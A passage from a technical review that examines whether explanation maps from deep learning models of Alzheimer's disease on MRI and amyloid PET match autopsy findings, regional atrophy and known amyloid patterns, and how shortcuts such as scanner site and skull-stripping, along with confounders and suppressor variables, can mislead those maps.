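Dyrba and colleagues also tested hippocampal volume alone as a classifier, a baseline that they say earlier CNN papers on MRI had not reported. In the German study, its AUROC for separating Alzheimer's dementia from normal cognition was 0.943, compared with 0.953 for the network. For MCI, the AUROCs were 0.774 and 0.775. They conclude that CNNs have limited value over volume measurements for this task. The similar accuracy is consistent with the network having learned mainly to detect hippocampal atrophy, though two classifiers can be equally accurate for different reasons. If it did,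 its map gives clinicians little beyond what commercial software for measuring the hippocampus already provides.

A human rating can replace the software measurement. Qiu, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal deep learning for Alzheimer's disease dementia assessment*, had neuroradiologists grade atrophy in several regions, mostly in the temporal lobe and the structures around the hippocampus. The average SHAP value in each region rose with the grade, and the correlations were statistically significant. Both the volumes and the ratings come from the same scan the network received, so they can confirm that a score follows visible shrinkage but not that Alzheimer's disease caused the shrinkage.

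### Comparison with autopsy

An autopsy gives independent evidence of the disease because the pathologist looks for plaques and tangles in the tissue itself. Qiu, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Development and validation of an interpretable deep learning framework for Alzheimer's disease*, compared a network's maps with autopsy reports. Their network takes a cube of the scan 47 voxels wide around each point in the brain and gives a probability of Alzheimer's disease for that cube. These probabilities form the map, so they didn't compute importance scores after training.

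The network was trained on ADNI scans and then applied to 11 participants in the Framingham Heart Study whose brains had been autopsied. Four of the 11 had confirmed Alzheimer's disease. Pathologists who didn't know the participants' clinical details had graded the density of tangles and of two kinds of plaque in each brain region. The average probability in a region rose with the grade in the hippocampal formation, the amygdala, the temporal lobe and the middle frontal region.

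This is the best reference available, but the evidence is limited. With 11 people, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.62 to be statistically significant, and even then the true value could plausibly be anywhere from almost 0 to about 0.9. The cubes are also large. At 1 mm per voxel, a cube centred on the amygdala includes much of the hippocampus, so high probabilities in both regions may come from the same tissue.

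Correlations that compare people within one region at a time can also be high when a network's maps contain no information about location. Suppose three people have plaque grades of 1, 2 and 3 in the hippocampus and 0, 1 and 2 in the frontal lobe. If a network gives the first person a probability of 0.3 at every point in the brain, the second 0.6 and the third 0.9, the probabilities correlate perfectly with the grades in both regions. Four of the 11 Framingham participants had the disease, so a network that merely separated the ill from the healthy would produce positive correlations in most regions. Ruling this out requires comparing regions within each person. Qiu and colleagues did so in their 2020 paper by laying a map over the graded regions, but only for one patient, which isn't enough to rule the problem out.

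The 2022 study has ten times as many autopsies, 110 in all, from three research cohorts. Qiu and colleagues trained a CNN to separate normal cognition, MCI and dementia, computed SHAP values in an early layer, and mapped them back to brain regions. They report moderate to high correlations between these values and the regional grades of plaques and tangles. The correlations were strongest in the temporal lobe, amygdala, hippocampus and parahippocampal gyrus, where an MRI model should do best. They describe the SHAP values in this comparison as population averages, so the result supports the pattern for the group but doesn't show that one person's map matched that person's brain.

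They also tested whether the network's overall dementia score rose with disease severity at autopsy. The score differed most clearly between stages of tangle spread (p ≈ 0.000001, 106 people). The differences were less clear for the density of one kind of plaque (p ≈ 0.003, 107 people) and for how far amyloid had spread (p ≈ 0.02, 55 people). This order fits the biology, because atrophy follows tau more closely than amyloid, although the last test was also weaker because it included fewer people. These results are good evidence that the score reflects disease, but they don't validate the maps, because a network could pass these tests by estimating severity from any part of the brain.

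Both studies used MRI. Autopsy would be a more direct reference for amyloid PET, because the tracer binds to the plaques pathologists count.

### Group averages and single patients

An average of many patients' maps can match the reference closely even when each patient's map matches it poorly. Suppose the reference and each patient's map both cover 5% of the brain. If one fifth of each map falls at random places inside the reference and the rest is scattered at random outside it, each map has a Dice overlap of 0.20 with the reference. Across a large group, about 20% of the maps highlight any given point inside the reference, and about 4% highlight any given point outside it. Thresholding the average map at 10% then gives a Dice overlap near 1.

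Wang and colleagues compared the reference with a map averaged over all 502 people, including the 252 healthy ones. Their Dice overlaps therefore describe the average map, and the overlap for an individual could be much lower.

A group reference also can't be used to judge the map for a single patient, because the visual variant and other unusual forms of Alzheimer's don't follow the group pattern. A map showing the typical pattern would score well for every patient, even those whose disease looks different.

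The appropriate reference for one person's map is a measurement of that person. On MRI, a researcher could rank the patient's regions by how far each volume falls below that of healthy people of the same age, then check whether the map's relevance scores follow the same order. On amyloid PET, the ranking could use the patient's own regional SUVRs. The closest existing check is the correlation that Dyrba and colleagues found between hippocampal relevance and hippocampal volume. Even with a correlation of −0.87, a person's hippocampal relevance typically differs from the value predicted by volume by about half a standard deviation. Maps can therefore agree well with volume across a group and still be badly wrong for individual patients.

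### Prediction and group difference

Every comparison with a map of atrophy assumes that the regions that changed most are also the ones that help a model most. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these can differ, because voxel-based morphometry tests each location separately for a difference between patients and healthy people, whereas a network combines all locations to predict the diagnosis. They expect the regions to overlap if the disease affects only limited regions and the network relies on a limited set of relevant regions. Neither condition guarantees that the regions will be the same.

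A model with two inputs shows why. Let d₁ and d₂ be how much smaller two regions are in patients than in healthy people, in standard deviations, and let r be the correlation between their sizes within each group. If sizes follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the best linear classifier gives the two regions weights in these proportions:

weight of region 1 = d₁ − r × d₂

weight of region 2 = d₂ − r × d₁

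Suppose the hippocampus is 1.5 standard deviations smaller in patients, the amygdala is 1.3 standard deviations smaller, and the two correlate at 0.9. The weights are 1.5 − 0.9 × 1.3 = 0.33 for the hippocampus and 1.3 − 0.9 × 1.5 = −0.05 for the amygdala. The amygdala has shrunk almost as much, but the model hardly uses it because the hippocampus already provides nearly all of the same information. A faithful map would leave the amygdala almost blank, and a comparison with the atrophy reference would count this as a miss.

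A model can also give weight to a measurement that carries no sign of the disease, called a suppressor variable. Suppose head size doesn't differ between patients and healthy people but correlates at 0.6 with hippocampal volume. The weights are then 1.5 for the hippocampus and 0 − 0.6 × 1.5 = −0.9 for head size, which is more than half the hippocampal weight in magnitude. A faithful map would highlight whatever part of the scan carried the head size information, and the comparison would count that as a false alarm.

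This changes how to read the linear model's Dice overlap of 0.479, the lowest of the four, in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. A linear model's weights are exactly what it uses to combine the voxels, so a map of them is faithful by construction. Wang and colleagues suggest that deep networks with recent explanation methods can produce more meaningful brain maps than linear models, but the linear model's low score may partly reflect the difference between the regions a model uses and the regions where patients and healthy people differ on average. A map made without a model, by subtracting the average patient's grey matter from the average healthy person's, would probably overlap with the reference better than any of the four, because the 77 studies behind the reference made the same kind of comparison.

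## What models trained on both scans have reported

Many models that combine PET with MRI use the tracer FDG, which shows how much glucose each part of the brain consumes and does not bind to amyloid. FDG has its own reference pattern, so these models provide little evidence about whether explanations match the known sites of amyloid. Fewer models use amyloid tracers, sometimes alongside FDG. Their high-scoring regions match the reference pattern more often on MRI than on amyloid PET, where several published rankings put tissue that the disease affects late or not at all first.

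### The regions that MREF-AD weighted most

The most detailed case is MREF-AD, the mixture-of-experts model that gives a gating weight to each of 14 brain regions per scan. Zhuang and colleagues used data from 1,530 ADNI participants, of whom 637 were cognitively normal, 557 had MCI and 336 had Alzheimer's disease. They used each person's last visit with both scans. The model received tables of regional SUVRs from PET and regional volumes from MRI, rather than images. A 29th expert handled age, sex, education, race and ethnicity.

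The paper appeared in December 2025 and was revised in June 2026. In the revision, MREF-AD classified 65.7% of people correctly and had an F1 of 0.664, averaged over ten random splits of the data. Labeling everyone normal would have been correct for about 42%. The best of the nine comparison models, a neural network built from decision trees, reached 64.4%, or two fewer people classified correctly in a test set of about 153. The published gating weights are averages over the test participants, about a third of whom the model misclassified.

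On MRI, the high-ranking experts were the temporal lobe, the ventricles, and the hippocampus and amygdala, which share one expert. All three experts belong to the MRI reference pattern. On a generous reading, the pattern also includes the parietal, cingulate and frontal experts, for a total of six out of 14. If the three named experts are the top three, a random ranking would put only disease regions there about 5% of the time. The match on MRI is therefore probably real, although the volumes are in cubic millimetres and also vary with head size.

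The amyloid ranking looks very different. Zhuang and colleagues name the brainstem, the striatum and the corpus callosum, a thick band of white matter that joins the two hemispheres. They also report a high weight for the hippocampus and amygdala on both scans. The tracer binds to the brainstem and to white matter in everyone, the striatum usually gains amyloid after the cortex, and the hippocampus and amygdala hold few plaques until late in the disease. The frontal, cingulate, parietal and temporal experts cover the typical early and intermediate sites, but none of them is among the four highlighted for amyloid. Four experts drawn at random would miss all of the typical sites about 21% of the time, so the ranking is not evidence that the model found the usual amyloid pattern.

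Zhuang and colleagues interpret these weights more favourably. They write that the amyloid regions reflect "strong molecular cues", and they take the brainstem's high weight on only one scan as a sign that the model can separate the signals specific to each scan. They conclude that the weights align with the known progression of the disease, citing the temporal and subcortical regions, whose place in the reference pattern comes mostly from MRI. They do not account for the tracer's non-specific binding.

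An expert can have a large gating weight and still favour no class, so a high weight for the brainstem doesn't establish that it supplied any evidence. If it did, non-specific binding is a more likely source than plaques. The strength of that binding differs between tracers, so it could indicate which tracer a person received. It could also help the model cancel noise in the cortical signal.

A high weight on the striatum is easier to justify. The reference pattern describes where amyloid appears first, but a model that has to separate MCI from dementia may gain more from a region that turns positive late. Almost everyone with an abnormal scan has amyloid in the precuneus, whereas amyloid in the striatum suggests a more advanced stage. A high weight on the striatum could therefore be faithful to the model and make medical sense, even though it looks like a mismatch with the reference pattern.

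Zhuang and colleagues could test these explanations by removing one regional expert at a time and measuring the loss in performance. Their published ablations remove only whole scans.

Zhuang and colleagues also show the weights for three people. In a cognitively normal person, the temporal lobe on PET had the highest weight. In a person with MCI, the corpus callosum and frontal regions on PET were weighted more heavily, and in a patient with Alzheimer's disease the emphasis was on the hippocampus and amygdala on MRI. They describe this as a shift across disease stages, but with one person per stage, it could equally reflect differences between individuals.

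### The scan with the most weight and the scan that matters most

The MRI experts together received slightly more weight than the amyloid experts. Zhuang and colleagues also measured how much each scan contributed by retraining the model without some of its inputs. The table shows accuracy in both versions of the paper.

| Inputs | 2025 version | 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Both scans and demographic data | 0.632 | 0.657 |
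| Without amyloid PET | 0.600 | 0.592 |
| Without MRI | 0.612 | 0.610 |
| Without demographic data | 0.611 | 0.638 |
| Amyloid PET only | 0.602 | 0.624 |
| MRI only | 0.592 | 0.568 |

In the revision, accuracy fell by 6.5 percentage points without amyloid PET and by 4.7 without MRI, the opposite order from their weights. The difference between these losses is small, since accuracy typically varied by about two points from one random split to the next. The difference was clearer in models given a single scan, which reached 62.4% with amyloid PET and 56.8% with MRI. The demographic expert's weight also didn't match its effect on accuracy. The weight was among the highest of all 29, but removing the expert lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points in the revision.

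The two measures capture different things, so their disagreement doesn't prove that either is wrong. Retraining shows whether the remaining inputs can replace the missing one. Since a PET scan also reflects some atrophy while an MRI scan reveals little about amyloid, a retrained model can make up for a missing MRI more easily than for a missing PET scan. But a clinician who read the weights as the importance of each scan would misjudge which missing scan would hurt the model's performance more.

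The regional weights are even less closely tied to accuracy. When the gating network set weights only for whole scans and demographic data, the revised model still reached 65.3%, less than one test participant short of the full model. If weighting regions adds almost nothing, many different regional rankings would have done about equally well, and training did little to favor one that reflects the disease. A version that kept only each person's three highest-weighted experts reached 64.2%, so most of the 29 weights can be dropped for any one person with little loss of accuracy.

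The revision also changed the gate. In the 2025 version, a two-level gate first divided the weight among the two scans and the demographic data, then among the regions within each scan, and Zhuang and colleagues found that this beat simpler designs. In the revision, a flat gate that assigns weights directly to all 29 experts did best, at 65.7% against 63.4% for the two-level gate. Yet both versions describe the regional ranking in almost the same words. If both designs really did produce the same ranking, that would be good evidence that it is stable, but the paper doesn't directly compare the two sets of weights.

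### Other rankings from ADNI

The basal ganglia, deep nuclei that include the striatum, also ranked high in an older model. In *Interpretable Graph Convolutional Network of Multi-Modality Brain Imaging for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2022) used MRI, FDG PET and amyloid PET (florbetapir) from 755 ADNI participants. Their network treats each of 90 brain regions as a point in a graph, connects it to the regions with the most similar measurements, and repeatedly mixes its values with those of its neighbours. They scored the regions with Grad-CAM. Judging by two example individuals per group, the putamen and pallidum, both part of the basal ganglia, were among the 20 highest-scoring regions in healthy people, people with MCI and patients.

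Zhou and colleagues conclude that the two regions are very important for identifying all three groups. The score can't be attributed to a particular scan, because the network receives a region's volume, glucose use and amyloid signal together. It also can't be tied firmly to the region, because each region connects to at least ten others, and after three rounds of mixing the values at the putamen contain information from much of the brain. Adding amyloid PET to the other two scans raised average accuracy only from 0.806 to 0.818, so amyloid in the putamen is unlikely to have contributed much. The agreement with MREF-AD is also not fully independent, since both models were trained on ADNI data and Li Shen is an author of both papers.

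Cong, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Enhanced Multi-view Multi-modal Alzheimer's Disease Prediction*, scored each scan separately, which makes their ranking easier to check. They used the same three kinds of scan from 851 ADNI participants and added data from six donated brains on which genes are active in which brain regions. The network separated Alzheimer's patients from healthy people with 98.0% accuracy. To rank its inputs, they removed the 348 regional measurements (116 regions in each of three scans) one at a time.

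Ten of the 15 most important measurements came from amyloid PET. Four were from the left and right hippocampus and parahippocampal gyrus, four were from parts of the cerebellum, and the other two were from the right anterior cingulate cortex and the left temporal pole. The cerebellum is a particularly poor match for the known disease pattern, since plaques reach it last. If Cong and colleagues used it as the comparison region for the SUVR, its values would differ little between people, and the remaining differences would reflect scanning and processing more than plaques.

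The procedure itself may have favoured unusual regions, because removing one measurement at a time understates the importance of regions whose signal others can replace. Many other cortical regions can substitute for the precuneus, whereas the signals of the hippocampus and the cerebellum follow the cortex less closely. The typical amyloid sites can therefore rank lower even when the network relies heavily on them as a group.

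Cong and colleagues write that the hippocampus ranks highly and is one of the first regions the disease affects. This is true of tangles and atrophy but not of plaques, which amyloid PET measures. Their MRI results do fit the early pattern, with the left amygdala and right hippocampus in the top 15. Zhuang and colleagues similarly describe the high weight of the hippocampus and amygdala on both scans as convergent evidence. When a region scores highly on both scans, the result can look doubly confirmed, although the reference pattern supports it only on MRI.

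The typical amyloid sites should be most useful to a model in early disease. When Cong and colleagues compared healthy people with people at an early stage of MCI, they listed only one amyloid measurement, which came from part of the cerebellum. Neither the precuneus nor the medial orbitofrontal cortex appeared among the amyloid measurements in any of their four comparisons between groups.

In their results, amyloid PET supplied most of the top measurements, but the network classified people better from MRI alone than from amyloid PET alone. This mismatch is the reverse of the one in MREF-AD.

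### The same regions in patients and healthy people

Castellano, Esposito and colleagues (2024), in *Automated detection of Alzheimer's disease*, trained networks directly on MRI and amyloid PET scans from OASIS-3. After correcting inconsistent diagnoses, they had 1,217 negative and 135 positive scans. They reduced these to 148 negative and 115 positive, and added rotated and mirrored copies of positive scans to balance the groups. A CNN with a separate branch for each scan type classified 95% of the test set correctly, compared with 91.7% for MRI alone and 81.7% for amyloid PET alone.

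Those percentages fit a test set of 30 patients and 30 healthy people, with the combined network classifying 28 of the patients and 29 of the healthy people correctly. If so, it classified two more people correctly than the network using MRI alone, and its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 98%. The accuracy reported for the PET network is higher than both its sensitivity (76.3%) and its specificity (78.8%, the share of healthy people it classified correctly). Accuracy always lies between the two, so at least one of the PET figures must be wrong.

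To explain the network, Castellano and colleagues computed Grad-CAM maps, averaged them within the 120 regions of an anatomical atlas and listed the top tenth, 12 regions for each type of scan in each group.

| Scan | Regions on both lists | Patients only | Healthy people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI | Postcentral gyrus (both sides), left precentral gyrus, middle and superior temporal gyri (both sides), right inferior temporal gyrus, left precuneus | Right precentral gyrus, right precuneus, left inferior parietal gyrus | Left inferior temporal gyrus, middle cingulate gyrus (both sides) |
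| Amyloid PET | Left postcentral gyrus, left precentral gyrus, left middle temporal gyrus, precuneus, middle cingulate gyrus, superior and middle frontal gyri (all both sides) | Left inferior frontal gyrus | Right middle temporal gyrus |

The left postcentral gyrus ranks first on all four lists, followed by the left precentral gyrus and the left middle temporal gyrus. Both scans show changes in the postcentral and precentral gyri, which handle touch and movement, only late in the disease, so ranking them highest is about the clearest possible mismatch. The hippocampus, amygdala and parahippocampal gyrus appear on none of the lists. The precuneus on PET and the temporal gyri on MRI fit the reference pattern.

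Castellano and colleagues call the temporal lobe the most critical area on MRI. They support this with research on the medial temporal lobe, a part of it that their lists don't include. They call the precentral gyrus and the precuneus early biomarkers of the disease. For the frontal regions on PET, part of the evidence they cite is reduced glucose use, which amyloid PET doesn't measure. Their discussion doesn't mention the postcentral gyrus.

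The lists for patients and healthy people share nine of 12 regions on MRI and 11 of 12 on PET. Castellano and colleagues take this to mean that the network consistently relies on the same areas to tell the groups apart. That is reasonable in principle, because detecting damage in a tissue requires examining that tissue in everyone. *AdaptAD* (2026) reports similar overlap for a network that stages Alzheimer's disease. Its maps, made from the MRI scan alone, ranked regions in the same order in 76 patients and 222 healthy people. Among the healthy people, the lateral ventricles received 2.5 times the share of the score that their size would predict, and the hippocampus received 1.47 times. When the researchers replaced the trained weights with random ones, the new maps correlated only weakly (0.22) with the originals, so the maps did depend on what the network had learned. The overlap in *AdaptAD*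 is plausible because it occurs in regions where atrophy is expected. In Castellano and colleagues' study, it occurs mainly in large areas of the outer cortex and could just as well mean that the maps depend little on the person scanned.

### Atlas alignment and missing slices

The region names on these lists may be wrong, because they depend on aligning each brain to the atlas. Castellano and colleagues describe cutting a box around the brain and resizing it to 128 × 128 voxels, but no alignment step. If there was none, a tilted head would shift the labels, perhaps by a centimetre or more. If the scans they explained included mirrored copies, left and right would be swapped in those copies, which could affect the finding that the left side leads every list.

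Grad-CAM also blurs the maps. In a network with four standard pooling layers, one position in the last convolutional layer covers about a centimetre of brain. The postcentral and precentral gyri are narrow strips that lie side by side, so a map this coarse can barely separate them. Both appear at the top of all four lists, probably because one bright patch covers them both.

The regions on the lists are also among the largest in the atlas. Summing a map's values within each region tends to rank large regions highest whatever the network has learned, as Böhle and colleagues found with their own maps. Castellano and colleagues write that they used the mean, which should not favour large regions, so either the match with region size is a coincidence or their calculation differed from their description.

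The researchers used only the central 50 horizontal slices of each scan because they had limited computing power. If the slices were 1 mm thick, they cover 5 cm of a brain that is more than 10 cm tall. The hippocampus lies in the lower half of the brain, so it might be missing from the lists because the slices didn't include it. But the inferior temporal gyrus, which lies at about the same height or lower, does appear on the MRI lists, so the slices probably reached the hippocampus if the labels are right. Grad-CAM also has a poor record of finding the hippocampus in networks that are known to use it.

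Castellano and colleagues acknowledge that the 50 slices may limit both the predictions and their interpretation. They also regret averaging the PET frames over time, and they suggest comparing the network with measurements of hippocampal volume. They did not make that comparison, so it is unclear whether the 95% depends at all on the regions on the lists or whether one measurement of the hippocampus could match it.

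The choice of slices can also make a map look better than it should. In *Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation for PET-Free Amyloid-Beta Detection from MRI*, Chiumento, Dietlmeier and colleagues (2026) trained a "teacher" network on amyloid PET and MRI together, then trained a "student" network to imitate it from MRI alone. The student predicted whether a person's amyloid PET scan would be positive, with an AUROC of 0.74 on OASIS-3 and 0.68 on ADNI. The researchers report that the student's maps concentrate on anatomically relevant parts of the cortex, and they regard this as support for clinical use.

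They did align every scan to a standard brain, so their labels are more trustworthy. But they used 40 vertical slices from a band around the midline, 40% to 60% of the way across the head. The band contains the precuneus, the posterior cingulate cortex and the medial frontal cortex, but leaves out the outer surface of the temporal lobe and most of the hippocampus. A map confined to this band is likely to highlight early amyloid sites whatever the network relies on. What a correct map would show is also unclear. MRI doesn't detect plaques, so the regions where plaques first appear on PET may not be the regions where MRI best predicts them.

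### Closer matches, and models of cognition

In *Comprehensively stratifying MCIs into distinct risk subtypes based on brain imaging genetics*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the ranking of brain regions that best fits the reference pattern on both scans. Their model, BigFirst, combines amyloid PET, FDG PET and MRI with about 360,000 genetic variants. They trained it to separate 100 Alzheimer's patients from 131 healthy ADNI participants, which it did with 93% accuracy, then used it to divide 417 people with MCI into low-risk (86) and high-risk (331) groups. On amyloid PET, the top ten regions included the medial orbitofrontal cortex, the middle cingulate gyrus, the precuneus and several frontal areas. On MRI, the hippocampus on both sides and the temporal lobe dominated.

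Shang and colleagues produced this list with a different kind of score from the others. They used sparse canonical correlation analysis, which looks for a weighted combination of regional measurements that correlates as strongly as possible with a weighted combination of the model's internal values, and sets most of the weights to zero so that only a few regions remain. These regions vary with the model's internal values across people, but a region can do so without the model using it if it rises and falls with a region the model does use. The early amyloid sites have a strong signal that differs greatly between people, so a correlation method is likely to select them. The match is therefore good evidence that the model's internal values track amyloid and atrophy, but weaker evidence that the model relies on those particular regions.

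The list also doesn't show how much amyloid mattered. When Shang and colleagues compared the low-risk and high-risk groups, brain volume differed almost everywhere, but the amyloid signal did not differ significantly in any region. They suggest that amyloid is an early marker and that everyone with MCI may already have raised levels. That doesn't fit ADNI well, since Palmqvist and colleagues found more than a hundred participants there with MCI and normal amyloid on both PET and spinal-fluid tests. Amyloid levels in spinal fluid did differ between the risk groups, but the division between them is probably based mainly on atrophy, whichever amyloid regions rank highest.

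Bhattarai, Thakuri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI-based Deep-SHAP for mapping the multivariate relationships between regional neuroimaging biomarkers*, used a neural network to predict cognitive test scores, rather than diagnosis, from regional measurements from MRI and from amyloid PET with Pittsburgh compound B. They explained the network with SHAP. They first tested the method on simulated data in which they had decided which regions mattered, and it ranked those regions highest. Few of the other studies made this useful check, but it applies to real scans only to the extent that the simulated regions were as strongly correlated with one another as real ones are.

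On amyloid PET, the leading regions were the inferior temporal, parahippocampal, inferior frontal, upper temporal and lateral frontal cortex. All but the parahippocampal gyrus are plausible amyloid sites. On MRI, the leading regions were the insula, lateral occipital cortex, medial frontal cortex, temporal pole and occipital part of the fusiform gyrus. This list is stranger, and it omits the hippocampus, whose loss is closely linked to failing memory. The model predicted global cognition, which also depends on language, attention and vision, and this may partly explain the difference. The explanation may also have attributed the effect of medial temporal atrophy to the adjacent temporal pole.

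An earlier study by the same group, *Predicting cognitive dysfunction and regional hubs using Braak staging amyloid-beta biomarkers*, used amyloid PET alone and found that the parahippocampal gyrus, the inferior temporal gyrus and the hippocampus were the strongest predictors of cognitive decline. It suggests that these regions may play a key role in early disease. But amyloid there is at least as likely to be a sign of advanced disease, since the study also found that cognitive decline went together with amyloid in regions of the middle and late stages. Amyloid in the hippocampus would then predict poor cognition because only people with advanced disease have it there, much as amyloid in the striatum might help MREF-AD to recognise dementia.

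MREF-AD and the models of Zhou et al., Cong et al. and Shang et al. were all trained on ADNI data, but the regions they rank highest on amyloid PET have little in common. Each ranking could be faithful to its own model, because amyloid rises in many regions together and different models can rely on different ones. But the rankings can't all show where the disease appears on the scan. The ranking that best matched known disease patterns came from the score that depends least on what the model uses.

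The table compares the top regions with the typical pattern of late-onset Alzheimer's disease. "Partly" means that the top regions include both typical sites and regions that the disease usually spares or affects late.

| Model | Score | Top regions on amyloid PET | Expected? | Top regions on MRI | Expected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MREF-AD, Zhuang and colleagues | Gating weight | Brainstem, striatum, corpus callosum | No; the striatum is a late site | Temporal lobe, hippocampus and amygdala, ventricles | Yes |
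| Castellano and colleagues | Grad-CAM | Left postcentral, precentral and middle temporal gyri, precuneus | Partly | Left postcentral, precentral and middle temporal gyri | Partly; hippocampus absent |
| Zhou and colleagues | Grad-CAM, one score for all scans | Putamen, pallidum | No; late sites | Same score as for PET | No |
| Cong and colleagues | Loss after removing one measurement | Hippocampus, parahippocampal gyrus, cerebellum | No | Left amygdala, right hippocampus | Yes |
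| Shang and colleagues | Correlation with the model's internal values | Medial orbitofrontal cortex, middle cingulate gyrus, precuneus | Yes | Hippocampus, temporal lobe | Yes |
| Bhattarai and colleagues | SHAP, for predicting cognition | Inferior temporal, parahippocampal and frontal cortex | Mostly | Insula, lateral occipital and medial frontal cortex, temporal pole, fusiform gyrus | Partly; hippocampus absent |

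## Spurious and confounded cues

The appearance of brain regions affected by Alzheimer's disease also depends on other factors. On MRI, hippocampal size varies with age, sex and head size, and the scanner affects how sharply the borders of the hippocampus appear. A model can therefore assign high importance to the right region while getting much of its accuracy from something other than the disease. Neither an explanation map that is faithful to the model nor a close match with the reference pattern rules this out.

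### Shortcuts, confounders and suppressor variables

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease, and the site that made the scan can be one. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) lists 3,269 ADNI scans by site. One site supplied 83 scans of patients and 24 of healthy people, another supplied 11 and 122, and four supplied only patients. Suppose a rule uses no information about the brain and labels a scan "Alzheimer's" whenever its site supplied a larger share of all the patients' scans than of all the healthy people's scans. On these scans, the rule is right for 70% of the patients' scans and 70% of the healthy people's. It would do worse on new people, because the same scans define the rule and test it, and many participants had several scans.

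If a network used this shortcut, its importance map would highlight the places where differences between scanners are easiest to detect. Some of these may be in the background, where highlighting would look wrong. But scanners also differ in contrast and sharpness, which affect how the borders of the ventricles and hippocampus appear, and a map that highlights those borders would seem to match the known disease pattern.

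A confounder is a factor related to both the image and the diagnosis. Age is the usual example, because older people are more likely to have Alzheimer's disease and tend to have smaller hippocampi even without it. A model may or may not exploit a confounder in the data. If it does, the explanation map highlights the tissue that changes with the confounder. For age on MRI, that includes the hippocampus and the ventricles, so the map matches the reference pattern.

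Suppressor variables, such as head size in the earlier example of a linear classifier, carry no disease signal but help a model cancel noise in another input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model needs a person's age to determine whether their reading is high.

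In their simplest numerical case, one input is the disease signal minus some noise, and the other is the noise alone. The best model adds the two, which cancels the noise exactly. For a person with a disease signal of 1 and noise of 3, the inputs are −2 and 3 and the output is 1. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives the inputs scores of −2 and 3, so the noise looks like the main evidence for disease. But if the noise were 5, the inputs would be −4 and 5, and the output would still be 1.

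According to Haufe and colleagues, gradients, LRP, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values, LIME and permutation importance can all assign importance to suppressors. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) adds that such methods do not distinguish a suppressor from a confounder. Researchers can often tell them apart without an explanation map, by checking whether the region's measurement differs between patients and healthy people. A suppressor doesn't differ between the groups, while a confounded region does, though the difference shrinks or disappears when researchers compare only people of the same age, for example.

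### Skull-stripping and the outline of the brain

Most studies remove the skull, scalp and neck from MRI scans before training, a step called skull-stripping. Tinauer and colleagues tested whether this step gives a network a cue. They used ADNI scans matched on age and sex, 990 from 159 Alzheimer's patients and 990 from 201 healthy people, and warped every scan to fit a standard brain. They trained the same small CNN on whole-head images and on skull-stripped ones.

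They then turned both kinds of image into pure black and white. A voxel became white if its brightness exceeded a threshold, set at 13.75%, 27.5% or 41.25% of the typical brightness of white matter. This removes the contrast between grey and white matter and keeps only shapes. They trained the network up to 30 times on each of the eight kinds of image, with different random splits and starting weights. They also tested the trained networks on scans from two Austrian studies, one of 304 healthy people and one of 178 patients. The table shows the average accuracy.

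| Image | Whole head, ADNI | Stripped, ADNI | Whole head, Austria | Stripped, Austria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original grey scale | 71.1% | 81.6% | 72.3% | 72.9% |
| Black and white, 13.75% | 62.5% | 78.1% | 52.5% | 58.5% |
| Black and white, 27.5% | 72.7% | 79.6% | 51.9% | 52.2% |
| Black and white, 41.25% | 78.0% | 81.6% | 69.5% | about 68% |

Tinauer and colleagues found that skull-stripping raised accuracy on ADNI by more than ten points, and that accuracy fell little when the stripped images were reduced to black and white. In the LRP maps, most of the relevance lay along the edge of the tissue. They conclude that the networks relied on brain outlines created by skull-stripping, which they call shortcut learning.

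The accuracies are good evidence that the networks used shape. The LRP maps are weaker evidence. Siegel and colleagues suspect that LRP favours sharp boundaries, and the sharpest boundary in the image is the edge of the skull-stripped brain.

But atrophy also changes the brain's shape. A shrunken brain has a smaller outline and wider grooves, and both remain visible in black and white. Tinauer and colleagues chose their cut-offs to preserve patterns of atrophy, and they report that the networks began to use the ventricles at 27.5% and the hippocampus at 41.25%. The black-and-white image that matched the original accuracy of 81.6% therefore contained much more than an outline. The one closest to a bare outline still reached 78.1%, but each test set had only about 54 people, so the 3.5-point gap is hard to interpret.

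The whole-head result at the highest cut-off also supports this alternative explanation. The network reached 78.0% accuracy on those unstripped images, so it doesn't need an artificial outline to get close to the best accuracy. Stripping may help simply by removing irrelevant tissue. *A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer's disease detection* reports a similar gain, from 78.2% to 82.0% on MRI and 82.0% to 85.8% on PET, and attributes it to less noise.

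The number of voxels left in each image was similar for patients and healthy people in whole-head images, but differed between the groups after skull stripping. The software may cut patients' brains differently, or the count after stripping may reflect brain volume, which the skull and scalp had hidden. An earlier paper from the same group, *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning*, names both atrophy and the stripping algorithm as possible sources of misleading edges.

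The Austrian scans provide the best evidence for a shortcut. On them, the advantage of stripping shrank from 10.5 points to 0.6, so most of the gain was specific to ADNI. The collapse of the black-and-white networks is less informative, because they also collapsed at the two lower cut-offs on whole-head images, which have no artificial outline. Tinauer and colleagues also found that brain volumes after stripping differed systematically between the ADNI and Austrian scans. A network that had learned a fixed volume threshold would fail after such a shift even if the volumes reflected real atrophy.

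Three experiments could separate the artificial outline from atrophy:

1. Ask experts to draw the brain's border on a few hundred scans, and record where the software's border differs. Train one network on the expert outlines and another on the differences alone. If the differences predict the diagnosis, the software creates a shortcut. If the expert outlines predict it, the outline carries real atrophy.
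2. Remove the skull with one fixed border for everybody, which is possible because the scans already fit a standard brain. If accuracy stays near 81.6%, the network doesn't need a personal outline.
3. Train on scans stripped by one program and test on the same people's scans stripped by another. Atrophy would survive the change of program, whereas a quirk of the first program would not.

Both explanations could be partly right. Site is a further possible cause, because Tinauer and colleagues matched age and sex but not the site.

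### Ageing and other diseases in the right region

Confounding is hardest to detect when it occurs inside a known disease site. Most models compare patients with healthy volunteers, so a hippocampus that is smaller for any reason, including ageing or LATE, counts as evidence for Alzheimer's disease. If the patients are also older than the volunteers, a model can reach useful accuracy by estimating age from the hippocampus.

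A researcher can work out how far age alone would go. If ages follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, then

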